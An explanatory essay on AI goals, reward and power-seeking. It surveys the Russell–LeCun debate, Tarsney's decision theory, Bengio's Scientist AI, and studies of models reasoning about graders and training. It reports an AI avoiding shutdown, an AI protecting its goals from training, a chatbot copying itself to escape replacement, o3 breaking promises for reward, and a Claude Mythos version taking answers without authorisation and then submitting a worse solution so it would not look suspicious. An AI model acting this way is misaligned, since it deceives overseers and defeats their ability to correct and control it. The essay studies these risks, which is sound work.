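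Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

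Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been on offer. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The tested models were capable of better work, since the judges preferred what they wrote 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The tested models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Consequences can therefore affect the quality of their work, but the ranking from the forced choices did not predict when they would.

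The patients who had lost self-activation likewise squeezed a handgrip hard when told to, but not harder for larger sums of money. The cause may be different in models, which may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real. Zhou and Ackerman also tested only the quality of writing. Still, if the rankings were goals, they should have had some effect here.

### Information, use and goals

Language models contain information about how likely they are to succeed, and part of it seems to come from pretraining. The evidence that they use this information is good but narrower. It comes mainly from experiments in which switching off one feature changed Llama's play, and adding a reward or punishment direction changed other models' behaviour. The sharp fall on MATH500 is weaker evidence because it could have other explanations.

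There is much less evidence that the models have goals of their own, in the sense of outcomes they adapt their actions to bring about. They do tend to avoid tedious tasks, but so far the evidence shows only a tendency in what they choose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* comes closer to showing a goal because it reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. Even that could be a habit learned from text in which people leave unpleasant conversations. Whether training on reward makes a model seek reward is a separate question.

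These findings fit Zador and LeCun's claim that machines don't acquire animal drives just by becoming intelligent, but they count against the broader claim that values and prediction errors belong only to brains. Language models aren't fully independent evidence, though, because they learned from people who felt hunger, fear and ambition and wrote about them.

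## Would leaving out reward make an AI system safer?

Leaving out reward would remove the danger that a machine learns to chase its score instead of doing its job. But even without a reward signal or an instinct for survival, a machine that ranks outcomes and plans ahead has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

### The robot that fetches coffee

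Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this argument in a public online discussion of Zador and LeCun's 2019 essay. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the robot off. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

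Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that the human switches the robot off first. The robot's expected value is 0.95 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button.

LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, just as nobody would build cars without brakes. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button would be enough, because pressing it gains only 0.05. He added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, and that people could correct the objective when problems appeared or build a second machine just to stop a rogue one. Zador thought that attacking people would be a poor plan, since they would fight back. An all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch.

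Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The penalty on the button doesn't prevent this, because shielding the switch also raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 1 and carries no penalty unless someone adds one.

They also disagreed about Facebook. LeCun said the company stopped maximising clicks when it saw the side effects, and that this showed people can correct a bad objective. Russell said the episode showed that people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Both are right, but Facebook's software had no plans about its own objective. A machine that predicted such a correction would have a reason to resist it, because after the change it would stop pursuing the outcomes it now ranks highest.

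LeCun also argued that a means to an end drives behaviour much more weakly than a built-in objective. He cited orangutans, which don't try to dominate each other. This may be true of animals, but a program that picks the highest-scoring plan will take every step in that plan, whether or not anyone built in a desire for that step.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute depended on whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

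Russell's argument applies only to an agent that ranks outcomes, plans over time, and has a world model that includes its own off switch. The program that measures 4 litres with two jugs ranks and plans, but it will never defend itself, because its model contains only jugs and water. If a programmer added to that model a person who might pull the plug and an action that locks the door, then asked for the plan most likely to succeed, the program would lock the door first, even though it still had no reward signal.

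The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in Quanta Magazine that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources to make sure nothing can stop them. But people also care about their time, their friends and staying out of prison, so the extra certainty isn't worth what they would have to give up. Mitchell's example supports LeCun's hope that a machine with enough well-chosen aims would behave sensibly, but it is less reassuring about a machine whose designers left out an important one.

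### How far the argument reaches

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to test this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over those outcomes, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

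Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, and others too, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a destroyed agent gets only one lottery, over what happens without it. A surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well.

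The argument can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a chance of one sixth each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of making one outcome likelier |
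|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that both agents would care about. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

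He expects the argument to be most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly total control, because such control would serve almost any goal. It is less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and takes resources. Having power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has complete power over the topping.

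Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which leaves out agents like Thornley's that don't rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent might have no preference between running for another hour and shutting down now. Tarsney also assumes that the agent's goals are random, whereas developers try to choose good ones. Tarsney takes no position on how hard that is, which was the main disagreement between Russell and LeCun.

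### Protecting a goal from training

One of the means Tarsney discusses is keeping one's goals unchanged. Some language models have begun to reason about this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally considers how its answers might shape later models through training. For example, it reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do. The test scenarios didn't mention training or future models.

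In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them later. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit of reasoning grew out of thinking about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, training on reward helped produce a model that thinks about resisting training.

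This is stronger evidence than an older demonstration that Hinton cited in 2025, in which a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, and had given it an email explaining how to copy itself. Because the chatbot was following a goal that people gave it, the test is poor evidence of a will to live, but it is a fair illustration of Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on one. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* similarly reports that strongly worded goals in the instructions greatly influenced how often the model deceived people.

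### Does a model come to want its reward?

The dangers described so far come from goals in general. Reward would add another if a system trained on it came to want the reward itself. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming this. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default.

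A method such as REINFORCE strengthens only actions that the agent has taken. If the tidying robot never presses its own reward button, no reward can strengthen button-pressing, and the robot may simply learn to tidy. It may also learn something nobody intended. In one experiment, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been on the right. Levine notes that trained agents often fail to adopt their reward as a goal, and says that a theory predicting which goals a training process will produce would be an important advance.

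Turner's argument doesn't apply to an agent that plans by scoring imagined futures with its reward function. In LeCun's proposed design, the agent does seek a low cost.

It is also weaker for a language model than for the robot, because the model's training text describes reinforcement learning and the model can therefore guess that it is being graded. Developers train it on thousands of tasks. Working out what the grader rewards and producing it earns a high score on nearly all of them, so training may strengthen that habit more than a goal specific to any one task.

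*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's model o3. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to please its grader behaves like one that wants to do what its developers want. To tell the two apart, the study trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers used training because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test and adjust its behaviour.

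The researchers compared versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Each version faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
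| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise almost 87% of the time before learning anything from the documents, so the large change was that it became honest when it believed honesty would score well. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model chose the reward over the user's request and gave an even number.

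Learning to cheat seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Those beliefs shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results don't overturn Turner's main point, since the early version of o3 had also learned from reward and showed much less concern for the grader. They show that further training can make a model more inclined to pursue its score. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether it pursues the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also measured the effect only on particular kinds of task, and a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

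OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that o3 increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during the same stage of training. In safety tests, the share of cases in which o3 said it was probably being tested for safety rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no safety tests. The model also did this more often in tasks where its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

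Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The first result is ambiguous because OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing its reasoning down. In everyday use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

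Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warns that reward-based training could end with AI systems taking control away from people. He is concerned that it rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Russell's argument about the coffee also explains how an agent could go from gaming a score to taking power. An agent that wants its grader's approval could best secure it by controlling the grader. Breaking a promise in a coding test is far from that. But Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was already trying to influence what its overseers would believe. This doesn't show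 that a takeover is likely, but it supports Christiano's account of what training is teaching the models.

### Writing a better reward

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, wants to improve reward instead of removing it. He points out that a reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect. If a programmer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a game, the learning method that produced a superhuman player will instead produce one that is extremely good at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may devote only a few paragraphs to what the reward should be. He sees the same neglect in neuroscience, where many people study how the brain learns from reward and few study the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what counts as a reward.

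Byrnes therefore calls for a field of "reward function design" that would, among other things, find out how human reward leads people, at least sometimes, to be compassionate and follow social norms. Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that machines lack our evolved instincts, but Byrnes thinks that a powerful learning agent without some counterpart to our social instincts could be indifferent to whether people live or die.

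A reward can depend only on what a person or system detects. In practice, a penalty for lying applies only to lies that are detected, so a learner can avoid it by lying better.

People also tend to reward the wrong things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. In Rigoli's example, the chocolate had a reward of 10 and opening the fridge had a reward of 0. A designer might add 1 point for opening the fridge because that is how one gets the chocolate. Given enough time, an agent would then keep opening and closing the door to collect the extra points.

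Designers can at least make such mistakes easier to see. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used reward to revise a model's written instructions and left its weights alone. When the reward function had a loophole, the revised instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. The researchers could delete those lines and keep the legitimate improvements. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what the model learns across billions of weights, where people can't read it directly. But a model may learn less from written instructions than from changes to its weights, and Biddulph and Carroll also explored using a second model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, to guide the revisions.

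### A scientist that only predicts

In 2019, Bengio doubted that people could be sure of getting a machine's objectives right. He and his colleagues proposed a system in 2025, called "Scientist AI", that wouldn't pursue objectives in the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that explain the data better. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as something to imitate, so a text about a machine that fears death would give it no reason to act as if it feared death.

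Bengio also wants to use such a system to check the actions of AI agents. Suppose an agent asks to change the settings of a power grid. A theory with a weight of 90% puts the chance of serious harm at 1%, and a theory with a weight of 10% puts it at 60%. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069

or about 7%. If the operators allow at most 2%, the system blocks the change. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have let it through.

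The Scientist AI would still need a training signal to learn which theories fit the data, but it would not rank outcomes in the world. For example, it would prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, but would have no preference between a working power grid and a failed one.

That separation is easy to lose. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training the system on how its published forecasts turned out would then reward it for influencing events. Training on past records avoids this because the system's answers can't change them.

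Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. The Scientist AI was still a research plan at that point, so the case for its safety was based on its design.

The most serious objection is that people want machines that act. Tarsney thinks people will choose to build agents because a machine that can carry out complex plans can do the work of an employee, though he doesn't assume that every capable system must be an agent. Levine adds that competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI, because those who refuse lose out to those who delegate. Levine's example is a trading program that outperforms human traders, although its creators can't explain how.

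Turning a predictor into an agent is also easy. A short program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The predictor still has no goals of its own, but the combined system ranks outcomes and plans. If locking the door makes success more likely, an accurate predictor's estimates will reflect that, and the program will lock the door.

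This commercial pressure favours machines that have goals but no drives. Di Paolo, who thinks that only a machine with a precarious body could really care about itself, used to ask his students whether they wanted a truly autonomous robot. Such a robot might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too dangerous. Customers will pay for a machine that pursues their aims and has no needs of its own. Zador and LeCun recommend roughly this kind of machine, and it is also the kind that worries Russell.

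Bengio replies that the Scientist AI can be useful even if agents are widespread, because it can guard against them. LeCun suggested a second machine for that purpose in 2019. The idea alarmed Russell, and Bengio took him to mean that armed guard robots could also have faulty objectives. A guard that only estimates risks and refuses permission for risky actions avoids much of that problem.

The guard would still have to judge correctly when a capable agent was trying to mislead it. Every refusal also loses its owner time or money, so a company could gain an advantage by raising the limit from 2% to 10% or switching the guard off. Better predictions can't solve that problem. Laws or an agreement among competitors would have to make companies keep the guard running.
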